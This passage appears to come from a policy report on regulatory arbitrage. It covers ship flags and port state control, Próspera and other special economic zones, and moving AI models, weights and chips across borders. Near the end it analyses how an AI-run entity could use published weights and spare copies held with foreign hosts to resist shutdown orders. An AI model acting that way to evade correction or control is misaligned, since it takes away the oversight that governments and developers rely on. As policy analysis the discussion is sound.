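Article 91 of UNCLOS appears to limit flags of convenience by requiring "a genuine link between the State and the ship", but it does not define the link or specify any consequence if it is missing.

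Guinea tried to use the requirement of a genuine link between a ship and its flag state after it seized the tanker Saiga in October 1997 for selling fuel to fishing boats off its coast. The Saiga flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, but a Cypriot company owned it, a Scottish firm managed it, a Swiss company had chartered it, and the crew was mostly Ukrainian. Saint Vincent sued Guinea over the seizure. Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality, because Saint Vincent had no jurisdiction over the owner or operator and so had no genuine link with the ship.

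The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) rejected this argument in *M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2)* (1999), relying partly on the drafting history. In 1956 the UN's International Law Commission had proposed that other states should have to recognise a ship's nationality only if there was a genuine link. Governments dropped that wording from the 1958 convention on the high seas, and UNCLOS followed the 1958 text. ITLOS concluded that the genuine link requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties better, and gives other states no ground to challenge a registration. A state that suspects poor control of a ship can report the facts to the flag state, which must investigate and, "if appropriate", act.

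The drafting history supports the tribunal's reading, but that reading leaves a weak remedy because it relies on the same flag state that has neglected its ships. A 1986 United Nations convention was meant to strengthen the link between ships and their flag states, but too few countries ratified it, so it never took effect. ITLOS repeated its view in a 2014 case about a Panamanian tanker. The outcome resembles *Centros*, also from 1999, in which Denmark had to accept a British company that did no business in Britain.

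### Port state control

In March 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission* lists a steering failure, poor monitoring of the ship's condition and inadequate crew training among the causes. Flag states are supposed to prevent such problems. European governments responded by checking foreign ships themselves. Fourteen countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU) in January 1982, and 27 maritime authorities in Europe and Canada now take part.

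The memorandum rests on a power that countries already had. A ship in port is inside the port state's territory, so local officials can inspect it whatever flag it flies. They apply international conventions on safety, pollution and labour, including to ships whose flag states never ratified them. An owner who picks a flag to escape one of these conventions therefore gains little if the ship calls at European ports. The process works as follows:

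1. The ship's operator or agent reports its arrival in advance. A shared database assigns the ship a risk profile based on its age, type, flag, classification society, operator and inspection record.
2. The port must inspect any ship that the system marks as Priority I, which includes ships whose periodic inspection is overdue. High-risk ships are due every five to six months, and low-risk ships every two to three years.
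3. An inspector checks the certificates and the general condition of the ship. Clear grounds for doubting that the ship matches its papers lead to a more detailed inspection.
4. The inspector orders the owner to fix any defects. If they are dangerous, the ship cannot leave until the owner has fixed them or arranged to sail directly to a repair yard.
5. The authorities record the result in the database and publish it.
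6. Repeated detentions can lead to a ban from every port in the region, as can leaving port in breach of a detention order. A first ban for repeated detentions lasts at least three months.

The Paris MoU also ranks flags every year, using the previous three years of inspections. The method treats a detention rate of 7% as acceptable and allows for chance. For a flag with N inspections, the two limits are:

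limits = 0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on a black list, one with fewer than the lower limit goes on a white list, and the rest go on a grey list. Cameroon, for example, had 44 detentions in 138 inspections between 2023 and 2025, above the upper limit of 15 for that number of inspections.

The ranking affects how often ships are due for inspection. A ship can count as low-risk only if its flag is white-listed and has been audited by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Delays in port cost owners money, so a well-ranked flag is worth paying for, and a registry has a commercial reason to turn away bad ships. Competition among registries can therefore raise standards, which is unexpected on Cary's account of company law.

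### How the flags compare

In 2025 the Paris MoU authorities carried out 16,474 inspections. According to the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), they found defects in 60% of them, detained ships in 688 cases (4.18%) and imposed 19 bans. Other regions run similar schemes. The Black Sea agreement's 2025 report gives a detention rate of 6.78%, its highest since 2007.

Detention rates differ far more among open registries than between the best of them and a traditional maritime country such as Greece:

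| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Share leading to detention | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 544 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 5.9% | White |
| Palau | 517 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 31.9% | Black |

An open registry can therefore supervise foreign-owned ships reasonably well. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho explains that a small state can do this with a few offices in shipping centres, reputable classification societies and a willingness to strike off substandard ships. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) also reports that the five largest open registries each had at most one poor result on 19 criteria. The International Chamber of Shipping, which compiles the table, represents shipowners, so the port inspections are better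 evidence.

Even the inspection figures reflect more than the effect of the flag. General cargo ships had a detention rate of 6.8% in 2025, against 2.0% for container ships, so a flag with many old cargo ships will look worse even if it is as strict as others. The lists also favour large registries. South Korea was on the grey list despite a detention rate of 4.1%, lower than Liberia's, because 219 inspections were too few to show that its true rate was below 7%.

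Panama moved up from the grey list to the white list in the latest ranking. Lloyd's List reported that it had introduced age limits, after finding that older ships accounted for most of its detentions, and had removed sanctioned tankers from its registry. But its annual detention rate rose from 5.2% to 5.4% in 2025. The upgrade therefore came from a worse year dropping out of the three-year count, and it is too early to credit the age limits. Liberia's long-term record is more encouraging. It was the flag of the Amoco Cadiz and is now on the white list, although its ships' detention rate was still slightly above average in 2025.

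Labour standards are harder to compare because the Paris MoU's annual report does not break down labour defects by flag. About a fifth of all defects in 2025 concerned the Maritime Labour Convention, which covers matters such as pay, food, accommodation and medical care. A special campaign on wages and employment contracts in late 2024 led to the detention of only 30 of 3,863 ships. However, inspectors spend only a few hours on a ship and may miss problems that the crew is afraid to report.

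### Ships that stay away from inspectors

Port state control works only if the ship enters a port where officials want to inspect it. The "shadow fleet", which carries sanctioned oil mainly from Russia, Iran and Venezuela, mostly avoids such ports. It has grown since Western governments capped the price of Russian crude oil at the end of 2022. Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* cites an estimate by Windward, a maritime data company, that the fleet had more than 2,100 vessels in early 2026. Its tankers are often old and poorly insured. They pass close to European coasts on their way to countries that still buy the oil, and the Paris MoU warns that ships that make no port calls fall outside its system.

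Some of these ships have valid registrations from states that welcome them. Gabon let a company based in the United Arab Emirates run its registry, and by 2024 the shadow fleet had made that registry the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage. The EU and Britain sanctioned the company in July 2025, but Cavalcanti de Mello Filho found no sign that it had changed its operations. Comoros, by contrast, took certification back from private operators.

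Other ships use a false flag, meaning the country they name never registered them. Fraudsters set up websites that imitate a government registry and sell forged certificates, sometimes in the name of a country that has no international registry. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the IMO had identified 587 such ships by November 2026, up from 529 in April. Of the ships identified by April, 356 had no classification society (Company of Master Mariners of Australia, *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags*), so probably nobody reputable was checking their condition. Registering in Gabon is arbitrage, but using a false flag is evasion because it is fraud.

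A warship may board a vessel on the high seas on reasonable suspicion that the vessel has no nationality. The law is less clear about what the boarding state may do next. On 13 November 2026 an EU naval mission boarded the tanker Midag in the Mediterranean, confirmed that its flag was false and let it sail on. A maritime expert quoted in The Insider's *EU naval mission targeting Russia’s “shadow fleet” has no port* (2026) pointed out that the mission had nowhere to take detained tankers. On 1 December another EU mission boarded the Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea, found that it was stateless and released it too.

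Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that any state may enforce its laws against a stateless ship. The EU missions have been more cautious, and gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026) distinguishes the power to check a ship's nationality from the power to seize it. Individual European countries have gone further than the missions, seizing more than a dozen suspected shadow tankers since the start of 2026. On 4 December, France, Britain and more than 20 other countries agreed to board more ships, but the agreement created no new power to seize them.

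Boarding powers are narrower still for a ship with a valid flag. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho proposes letting other states disregard a flag if the flag state deliberately shelters such ships. The ship would keep its nationality, but the flag state could no longer insist on exclusive jurisdiction. This would close the gap that *Saiga* left, and it follows from the idea that jurisdiction comes with duties. However, the boarding state would judge the flag state's intentions, and a government could use that power against a rival's trade. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho accepts that this judgment may not be clear-cut and that the boarding state might still need to contact the flag state first.

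### A company that has no ship

European governments found a way to control foreign-registered ships without winning the argument about the genuine link. They left Liberia free to register whatever ships it liked and exercised control at the port, a physical place that a ship trading with Europe cannot avoid. Countries could treat an AI-run entity similarly, accepting its foreign registration but setting conditions on its access to things it needs locally. For a software company, these might include customers or, less certainly, a data centre.

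Sharing records would also help, because a ban from 27 countries could ruin a company that a ban from one small country would hardly hurt. Governments could likewise rank company registries by how often their companies break the rules elsewhere, and examine companies from the worst registries more often. A registry that earns fees from reputable companies would then have a reason to refuse disreputable ones.

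Port state control also depends on officials being able to detain a ship and identify it by an IMO number that stays the same when its name, owner or flag changes. A company, however, can dissolve and pass its software to a new company with a clean record. Ship inspectors work from detailed, widely accepted standards, so they can agree on whether a fire door closes properly. Countries have no comparable standard for AI systems that decide who gets a loan.

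The online lender that had nothing in country C except borrowers is in roughly the same position as a tanker that passes the coast without stopping at a port, because C has nothing to detain.

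## Special economic zones that write their own rules

A company can sometimes get different rules without leaving a country, because many governments set aside special economic zones, areas where some national rules do not apply. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, last counted these zones in 2019 and found more than 5,400 in 145 economies, up from 79 zones in 1975. UNCTAD's *The Sustainability Practices of Special Economic Zones* (2024) still uses the 2019 count. EnterpriseAM cites other counts of about 4,900 and 7,000. Such differences are unsurprising because it is hard to find out which announced zones ever opened.

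### How far zones depart from national law

| Kind of zone | What changes inside it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Customs zone | No import duty until goods enter the local market | Foreign-trade zones in the United States |
| Tax and licensing zone | Lower taxes and faster permits | Duqm in Oman |
| Financial centre | Its own commercial law, courts and regulator | Dubai, Abu Dhabi |
| Privately run zone | Most civil law and business regulation | Próspera in Honduras |

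The United Arab Emirates exempts its financial centres from federal civil and commercial law, though not from criminal law. The Dubai International Financial Centre has written its own company and contract law, and Abu Dhabi Global Market applies English common law directly. Each has its own courts and financial regulator. In Abu Dhabi, for example, a company that offers securities to the public must follow the Financial Services Regulatory Authority's *Guidance on Preparing a Prospectus* (2024). A bank that moves into one of these centres comes under a different public supervisor, whereas in Próspera a bank's main supervisor can be a private insurer.

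### The company behind Próspera

Honduras amended its constitution in 2013 and passed a law creating zones called ZEDEs, from the Spanish for employment and economic development zones. Honduran criminal law still applied in a ZEDE, but the zone could make its own rules on most other matters, subject to a national oversight committee. Contract and property disputes had to go to arbitration.

Honduras Próspera, an American company founded in 2017, set up its zone on the Caribbean island of Roatán and later extended it to the mainland port of La Ceiba. By January 2022 the zone covered 1,006 acres. According to Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the company's main business is "governance as a service", which means providing municipal services for profit. It also buys land, which becomes more valuable once it is inside the zone. The effective tax rates are 5% of personal income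 and 1% of a business's gross income. The zone's code is now more than 4,000 pages long.

### Choosing a rulebook

Firms in industries that governments usually regulate, such as medicine, finance and construction, can choose the rules they will follow. Frazee, in *The Role of Regulatory Insurance for Traditionally Regulated Industries*, a guide on Próspera's help site, describes four options:

1. The industry rules of Honduras or of another approved jurisdiction, as if the firm were operating there.
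2. Rules that the firm has written itself and the zone has approved.
3. Rules that another firm proposed earlier and the zone approved.
4. The zone's common law code, based on American models, which applies if the firm chooses nothing.

Frazee's *Health Industry Regulation* lists 34 foreign jurisdictions whose medical rules a clinic can choose, including Germany, Japan, Dubai and El Salvador. Texas would have no reason to issue a permit to a clinic that chose the rules of Houston, so the clinic would need only a good-faith substitute, such as a sworn statement from a retired Houston inspector that it would have passed inspection.

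A firm that writes its own rules must show that they protect people's rights at least as well as the other options, but it can start operating under them while the zone considers its petition. Próspera's *Petition for optimal regulation* explains that the national committee then had 15 days to approve the result, instead of the usual 60. According to *Seshat Bank Case Study* (2023), Seshat Bank's founder made a custom rulebook the first priority, months before the bank finished raising its initial capital.

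The common law code has few detailed requirements but heavy penalties. A firm that wrongfully injures someone can owe three times the damages. Its owners and managers can be personally liable for up to their last year's salary or their investment, whichever is greater.

Frazee also advises firms to define their business narrowly. For example, a cash machine operator should call itself a "credit intermediation" business rather than a bank, because banks face more rules. This is ordinary regulatory arbitrage inside a zone that already lets firms choose their rules. The online lender described earlier depended on an accidental gap between three countries' laws, but in Próspera it could propose its own lending rules.

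### Insurance in place of a licence

A regulated firm needs liability insurance before it can open. The insurer examines the firm's plans and staff, and can refuse cover. During the first months, the insurer supervises the firm closely and has wide discretion to intervene. After that, the firm hires an expert to certify its compliance, usually every quarter, and the insurer's auditor makes random checks about twice a year. If the insurer cancels the policy, the firm can no longer operate legally in the zone.

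The zone's public financial regulator has power over a firm only if the firm's chosen rules or insurance policy provide for it. Frazee notes that banks may need this regulator anyway, because foreign banks and tax authorities may not accept supervision by an insurer alone.

Próspera argues that insurers find the right level of scrutiny because they lose money if they apply too much or too little. The argument has some merit, since an official who overlooks a dangerous clinic does not normally pay its victims. But health professionals need only $500,000 of cover a year, and one badly injured patient could cost more than that. Beyond the policy limit, the insurer has no financial reason to prevent further harm.

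The default insurer is not clearly independent either. It is affiliated with the zone's service provider, which Honduras Próspera formed and which earns more when more firms arrive. The insurer's standard policy covers only awards from the zone's default arbitration centre, which Honduras Próspera also helped to found. The centre's arbitrators include retired Arizona judges, which is some reassurance of competence, but an injured person still has to claim within a system that the developer built.

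### The repeal and the court ruling

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 after promising to abolish the zones. In April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the ZEDE law and to remove the zones from the constitution. The constitutional change needed a second vote, which never succeeded. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the whole framework had been unconstitutional from the start.

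Honduras Próspera objects that the court had upheld the zones three times before, and accuses Castro's government of filling the court with allies. The zones' supporters had also benefited from a change of judges. The Supreme Court rejected an earlier version of the zones in 2012, and two months later Congress dismissed four of its judges, who had also ruled against a police reform. Political control of the court is therefore little help in deciding which ruling was legally right.

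The company also says the zones were never unpopular, citing a poll in which only 3% of Castro's voters named them as a main reason for their vote. But people can oppose a policy without voting mainly on it. The unanimous repeal is better evidence of public opinion, since parties that had supported the zones also voted for it.

### How a repealed law can keep its force

Investors in a project that takes decades worry that a later government will change the law. A stability clause is a promise that the existing rules will continue to apply to them for a fixed period. Honduras Próspera relies on several such promises:

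- **The ZEDE law.** If Congress repealed it, it would remain in effect for existing investors for the period in their agreements, with a transition of at least ten years.
- **A treaty with Kuwait.** Honduras promised Kuwaiti investors 50 years of stability in the zones. Honduras Próspera is not Kuwaiti, but the ZEDE law and a trade agreement with the United States, known as CAFTA-DR, both contain most-favoured-nation clauses. These entitle an investor to treatment as good as Honduras gives investors from other countries, so the company claims the same 50 years.
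- **A contract.** The company signed its own stability agreement in March 2021 and amended it that November, ten days before the election.

*Honduras Próspera*, by the company's co-founder Erick Brimen, also lists as a protection the rule that Congress needed a two-thirds vote to change the ZEDE law substantially. The rule did not prevent the law's repeal, because the vote was unanimous. The treaty protections have lasted longer because a Honduran majority cannot cancel them alone. CAFTA-DR lets investors take a dispute to international arbitrators, usually at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which is part of the World Bank. If investors win money, courts in other ICSID member countries can enforce the award against Honduran assets.

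Arbitrators cannot reinstate a repealed law, and under CAFTA-DR a state that loses can pay damages instead of returning property. Treaties therefore do not prevent a repeal, but they can make it expensive. A government may tolerate a zone it considers illegal if the damages could be high enough, particularly while it does not know how much it might owe.

Stability clauses are useful in countries with a history of broken promises, because investors might otherwise stay away or demand much higher returns. A fifty-year clause is harder to defend because it covers more than twelve Honduran presidential terms, so most of the voters it would bind were too young to vote in 2013 or had not been born.

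### The $10.7 billion claim

Honduras Próspera began arbitration in December 2022 and demanded about $10.7 billion. This was about two-thirds of Honduras's annual budget, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Honduras threatens withdrawal from investment dispute tribunal over $11 billion claim*. Reuters' *Honduras moves to exit World Bank arbitration body* (2024) reported that Honduras started to leave ICSID in early 2024. Leaving does not end cases that have already begun, and a year later the tribunal held that the company did not have to go through the Honduran courts first.

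The claim is now much smaller than the original figure, which news reports still often give. In October 2025 the company asked the tribunal to restore its rights or award $1.63 billion, plus $1 million for harassment. Its experts estimated that the business would have been worth $1.69 billion without the repeal and was now worth $63.7 million. They still valued the full business plan at about $10.6 billion. Even the smaller claim is nearly ten times the $166 million the company says it has raised, so it depends heavily on profits the zone had not yet made. Paying it would cost Honduras about $150 per person.

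Honduras argues that the case affects its essential security interests and that Próspera was never lawfully established. It asked the tribunal to decide these and other objections first. The tribunal refused in March 2026, partly because it would have had to examine the same facts again later (ICSID, *Procedural Order No 6*, 2026). The tribunal has not yet decided whether Honduras owes anything.

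### Próspera in 2026

Castro left office in January 2026. Her successor, Nasry Asfura, belongs to the party that created the zones, and in March he signed the ICSID convention so that Honduras could rejoin. According to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026), Indigenous and human rights groups opposed rejoining because they think the system puts foreign capital before collective rights. Honduras's membership took effect on 16 August.

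The Supreme Court's ruling still stands. *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) describes the zones as legally void, but El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) reported in June that Próspera was still expanding on Roatán. In September the attorney general's office filed a complaint against two people linked to the zone, and Próspera responded by proposing talks (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026). By late October opponents were protesting against what the left-wing outlet Tercera Información, in *Honduras* (2026), called a new push to privatise parts of the country.

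### Do zones make countries richer?

Defenders of zones like Próspera point to places that grew rich under different rules from their neighbours', and Astral Codex Ten's *Prospectus On Próspera* cites Shenzhen, Dubai, Hong Kong and Singapore. They argue that poor countries often cannot reform their laws because powerful groups benefit from the existing ones, but a new city on empty land threatens fewer of those groups. They add that if the experiment fails, most of the country is unaffected, and that those who move in have agreed to the rules.

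Some zones have clearly helped. The economist Jin Wang found in 2013 that Chinese municipalities with zones attracted more foreign investment, and that wages there rose by more than the cost of living. But China's zones belonged to a strong state that also built roads and ports and opened the economy to trade, so they are weak evidence for private lawmaking. Results elsewhere are less impressive. Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong used satellite images of night-time light to measure activity in zones in 22 countries, and found in 2019 that growth was hard to sustain. More than a third of the 114 national investment agencies surveyed in UNCTAD's *Special Economic Zones* reported underused zones.

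Próspera is too small and recent to settle the question, and its legal troubles have probably kept investors away. The company says it has created thousands of jobs and that 40% of the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock depends on the zone, but these figures come from its own legal pleading.

Critics object first to the loss of sovereignty. The Intercept (2024) portrays investors using the World Bank to enforce the policies of a discredited government that voters had removed. Critics also object that a zone's effects reach beyond its border. Doctors in Próspera can use any drug that Honduras or a listed jurisdiction has approved. A patient who flies in for treatment may need care for side effects at home, where the health service did not agree to the zone's rules. Próspera replies that its rules protect the surrounding environment, and they do require anyone who damages the coral reef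 to pay to restore it.

The defenders' argument from consent is convincing for a software firm whose customers are all in the zone. It is much weaker for a clinic with foreign patients, and it does not apply to Honduran taxpayers, who would have to pay any award.

### Zones that court AI companies

A 2026 royal decree created the Artificial Intelligence Special Zone in Muscat, Oman, where companies can receive up to 30 years' exemption from corporate income tax and need no minimum capital. Decree's *The Artificial Intelligence Special Zone in Muscat* (2026) explains that Omani law and courts still apply there, including a ban on hiring foreign software engineers. That ban could matter more to an AI company than the tax exemption. Oman's new international financial centre has its own law and courts, so the ban does not apply there, and an AI company might find the centre more attractive than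 the AI zone.

Próspera makes the most direct offer to AI agents. Its *A jurisdiction for AI agents* advertises that an agent can form a company there entirely through the registry's programming interface. The agent does not become a legal person, and the registry still checks identity, sanctions lists and beneficial ownership, so an agent without a human owner might fail the checks.

The larger problem is that the registry depends on a framework the Honduran Supreme Court has declared void, so a foreign bank or court could reasonably doubt that a company registered there legally exists. For now, an agent's owner would be safer with an ordinary Delaware LLC.

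Other offers are mostly promotion or plans. Innovation City, a free zone in Ras Al Khaimah, has put business identities on a blockchain. Middle East AI News' *RAK's Innovation City puts business identity on blockchain* presents this as preparation for an economy of AI agents, but a digital identity does not give an agent any new legal powers. Dubai's financial centre has announced that it will build AI into its legal framework. A 2023 rule already requires firms there to tell people when an autonomous system processes their personal data. In Zanzibar, a technology company plans a "Cyber City" on 71 hectares, but the site was still bare ground when Bloomberg's *Crypto Adherents Advance a Vision for City-Building in Zanzibar* appeared in January 2026.

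Some proposals would not need a zone. Argentina's bill would apply nationwide, and *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a plan to test a new type of company under official supervision.

In the United States, Donald Trump proposed in 2023 to charter up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. Próspera's chief of staff, Trey Goff, was among those who lobbied for the idea in 2025. The lobbyists wanted firms in these cities to be able to test drugs or build nuclear reactors without prior approval from federal agencies. A president can make federal land available but cannot suspend the statutes that require those approvals, so such a city would need an act of Congress. Even then, an AI company based there would have to follow other states' consumer laws when it sold to their residents, unless Congress overrode those laws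 too.

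## Moving AI models and computing across borders

An AI company that wants lighter regulation in another country has to decide what to move there. Its chips need a building, electricity and cooling. Its code and model weights are files that anyone who has them can copy. Its products, such as images or loan decisions, can reach customers on another continent within seconds.

### What moves, and how fast

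| What the company moves | Time | Rough cost | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre (one gigawatt) | A year or more to build another | $35 billion to $60 billion | The host country, and countries that control the supply of chips |
| Chips it already owns | Days or weeks | Freight, installation and lost working time | Customs and export licensing officials |
| Weights and code (one terabyte) | About 13 minutes on a ten-gigabit connection | Under $100 in network charges | The country where the holder is, if it finds out in time |
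| Outputs of a hosted model | Seconds | Often less than a cent per request | The host country, or the customer's country by blocking access |

The data centre figures are industry estimates from 2025, and chips and other equipment account for most of the cost. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte.

A government has little chance of stopping a transfer of model weights while it is under way. It can threaten the people involved beforehand or seize a machine afterwards, but seizing a machine leaves the other copies intact. In January 2025 the United States adopted a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but abandoned it in May, two days before companies had to comply. Weights are useless without suitable chips, so a company that can copy its model anywhere can still run it only where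 it can get computing power.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

The location of the computers used to train a model can determine whether its developer has infringed copyright. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability is an English company, but it rented a computing cluster outside the UK from Amazon, and UK copyright law covers only copying done within the country. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court noted that Getty had dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that any training took place in the UK.

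The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) treats it as an established fact that Stability trained its model abroad, but the judge in Getty's case against Stability made no finding on this. Stability had always said that it trained the model abroad, and Getty could not show otherwise. People suing a developer often have no way to find out where it trained its model. According to Pinsent Masons, Getty complained after the ruling that weak transparency requirements make it hard even for large companies to protect their work.

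British law also bars importing infringing copies made abroad. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article, but the judge disagreed because the model's weights do not store the pictures and so are not a copy of them. If the weights had been an infringing copy, offering them for download in Britain would have broken the law, as LexBlog notes. A British customer who uses a model on a foreign server does not import it.

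The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, and the case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. If Getty wins, a developer that trains a model abroad could no longer safely offer such weights for download in Britain, but it could probably still serve British customers from foreign machines.

Training a model abroad exposes a developer to the copyright law of that country, which may be no less strict than the law at home. According to Mills & Reeve, Getty has a parallel case in California, in which it alleges that the training took place in the United States.

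Japan would be a better choice for a developer that wants to avoid such claims. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has let anyone, including businesses, copy works for data analysis, unless the copying is also meant to let people enjoy the works or would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Britain's exception for data analysis covers only non-commercial research. On the High Court's reading, a company could therefore avoid British copyright claims over training by training its model in Japan and serving British customers from a third country. An output that closely copied a photograph could still infringe.

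Moving training abroad closely fits Fleischer's definition of regulatory arbitrage, because the engineers can stay in London and build the same model while only the location of the rented machines changes. The EU has tried to close this loophole by expecting developers that sell there to respect its copyright opt-outs wherever they train.

### Manus

Manus, a developer of AI agents, moved its headquarters and team out of China but did not escape Chinese control. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Manus launched its agent in March 2025. That summer the company moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Singapore offered easier access to American investors and AI models. Meta bought the company for more than $2 billion on 29 December 2025.

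China's commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus in January 2026. On 27 April the country's top economic planning agency ordered the companies to cancel it (China Money Network, *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition*, 2026). The authorities cited national security. Meta had said the purchase complied fully with the law, but it began to undo the deal. From the start of June it barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Stenlund's *Efter stoppad Meta-affär* (2026) reports that Manus's founders and investors then bought the company back.

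In August Manus announced that it was independent again and would delete data that some users had generated since Meta bought it. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that the company completed a funding round of more than US$500 million in October, led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Manus plans to hire in China again as well as abroad. In June it was reportedly considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could later list in Hong Kong, though that process will not begin before 2027.

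China treated the sale as a transfer of technology developed in China. It did not need to challenge the company's registration in Singapore, because registering elsewhere does not change where a company's technology was developed. China also had leverage over Meta, the buyer, because advertisers based in China brought it about $18 billion in revenue in 2024. It is hard to tell from one case whether the technology's origin or this leverage mattered more. China began its review only after Meta's purchase, when Manus had been in Singapore for about six months, so it might have tolerated the move if no American company had bought the business.

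The order could reverse the change of ownership, but it could not undo whatever Meta's engineers had learned. Meta had owned Manus for about five months by the time it cut off access.

### Published weights

China could undo the sale of Manus because Meta had a company to give back, but nobody can take back the copies of a model once its developer has published the weights. The first public versions of Stable Diffusion were released for download in August 2022, and two months later Stability reported more than 200,000 downloads. The model needed less than ten gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card, so people could run it at home, and experts could modify it or train it further.

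Getty's lawsuit against Stability shows how little control a developer has over downloaded copies of its model. Stability blocked the prompts that Getty said had produced infringing images, and Getty dropped its claim over outputs partly for that reason. Stability can enforce that block on its own servers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the same prompts. Stability did not publish the weights of a later version, 1.6, so it could still restrict how customers used it.

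The largest open-weight models are harder to run. A trillion parameters at one byte each would fill most of the memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips. A home computer has far less memory than that, but a small company could rent a server with enough.

Published weights would make an AI-run entity much harder to shut down. If the entity depends on a developer's hosted model, the developer can close the entity's account, and a government can order the developer to do so. Such an order has no effect on an entity that runs its own copy of published weights. A government would have to act against the entity itself or the company that hosts its server, but the entity can keep a spare copy with a host in another country.

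### Who controls the chips

Governments have more control over chips because very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold outside China. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. In 2025, researchers at Oxford University counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI.

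American export controls take advantage of this concentration. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The requirement also covers many chips made outside the United States with American technology, so American law can apply to a shipment from Taiwan that never passes through the United States. The policy changes often. In January 2026, the United States began to consider applications for some chips case by case, after refusing nearly all of them.

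These controls limit where chips can go, but they are less effective at limiting who uses them. Chinese companies have trained models on Nvidia chips rented in South-East Asia, and as of early 2026 American rules generally did not treat such rentals as exports. A company can therefore register in a country with no advanced chips and rent computing elsewhere. It would still depend on the country that hosts the data centre, because officials there can inspect the building or cut off its power.

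### HavenCo

In 2000, American entrepreneurs tried to put computers beyond the reach of any government. Their company, HavenCo, operated from a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the British coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) describes the founders' plan to run a "data haven" there that would host unpopular speech.

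Sealand had a weak claim to be a state, and Britain had extended its territorial waters in 1987 to include the platform. But HavenCo failed without Britain having to invade. It attracted few customers and quarrelled with the Bates family, which took over the business in about 2002. The service went offline in 2008.

In *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Grimmelmann argued that any business depends on the rule of law where it operates. HavenCo's founders had left the Caribbean island of Anguilla partly because they feared its laws might change. On Sealand they depended on one family, and no independent court could help them if that family broke its promises. This is a convincing explanation of HavenCo's failure, and an AI-run entity that needed secure property or enforceable contracts would face the same problem.

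### Data centres at sea and in orbit

Engineers have since proposed data centres at sea and in orbit, mainly for cheap cooling or solar power. Neither place is free of law:

| Location | Whose law applies to the installation |
|---|---|
| Up to 12 nautical miles from the coast | The coastal state's |
| Commercial platform 12 to 200 nautical miles out | The coastal state's, because it has exclusive jurisdiction over such structures |
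| Ship on the high seas | The flag state's |
| Satellite | That of the state that registered it |

A ship full of servers, flying the flag of a country with no AI rules, would come closest to what HavenCo wanted. In 2023 a venture called Del Complex advertised computing barges in international waters as a way to avoid regulation, but the venture was an art project. A real ship would need chips that may require an export licence, and fuel and spare parts from some port. Its data would travel through a cable that comes ashore in some country, or through satellites that need a licence to serve customers on land. The flag protects only the ship, so a court could still act against the owner's bank account or managers on land.

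A company has less choice over which state regulates it under space law than under the law of the sea. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state keeps jurisdiction over the satellites it registers and must authorise and continually supervise what its companies do in space. Only a launching state can register a satellite, meaning a state that launched it, arranged the launch or provided the territory or facility. Launching states can also be liable for damage the satellite causes, so they have reason to be careful about whom they let launch. A company could look for a lenient launching state, but it could not buy a registration from a state with no part in the launch, the way a shipowner can buy a flag. When SpaceX proposed up to a million data-centre satellites in January 2026, it had to ask the American communications regulator for permission.

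## How AI could find and combine gaps between legal systems

A company can already place its registration, profits, assets and computing in different countries, but most companies use very few of the legal gaps this makes available. Elizabeth Pollman asks why in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, since there are many differences between laws to use. The usual answer starts from Victor Fleischer's Texas Law Review article, which lists five constraints: law, transaction costs, professional restraint, ethics and politics. AI planning would weaken some of these much more than others.

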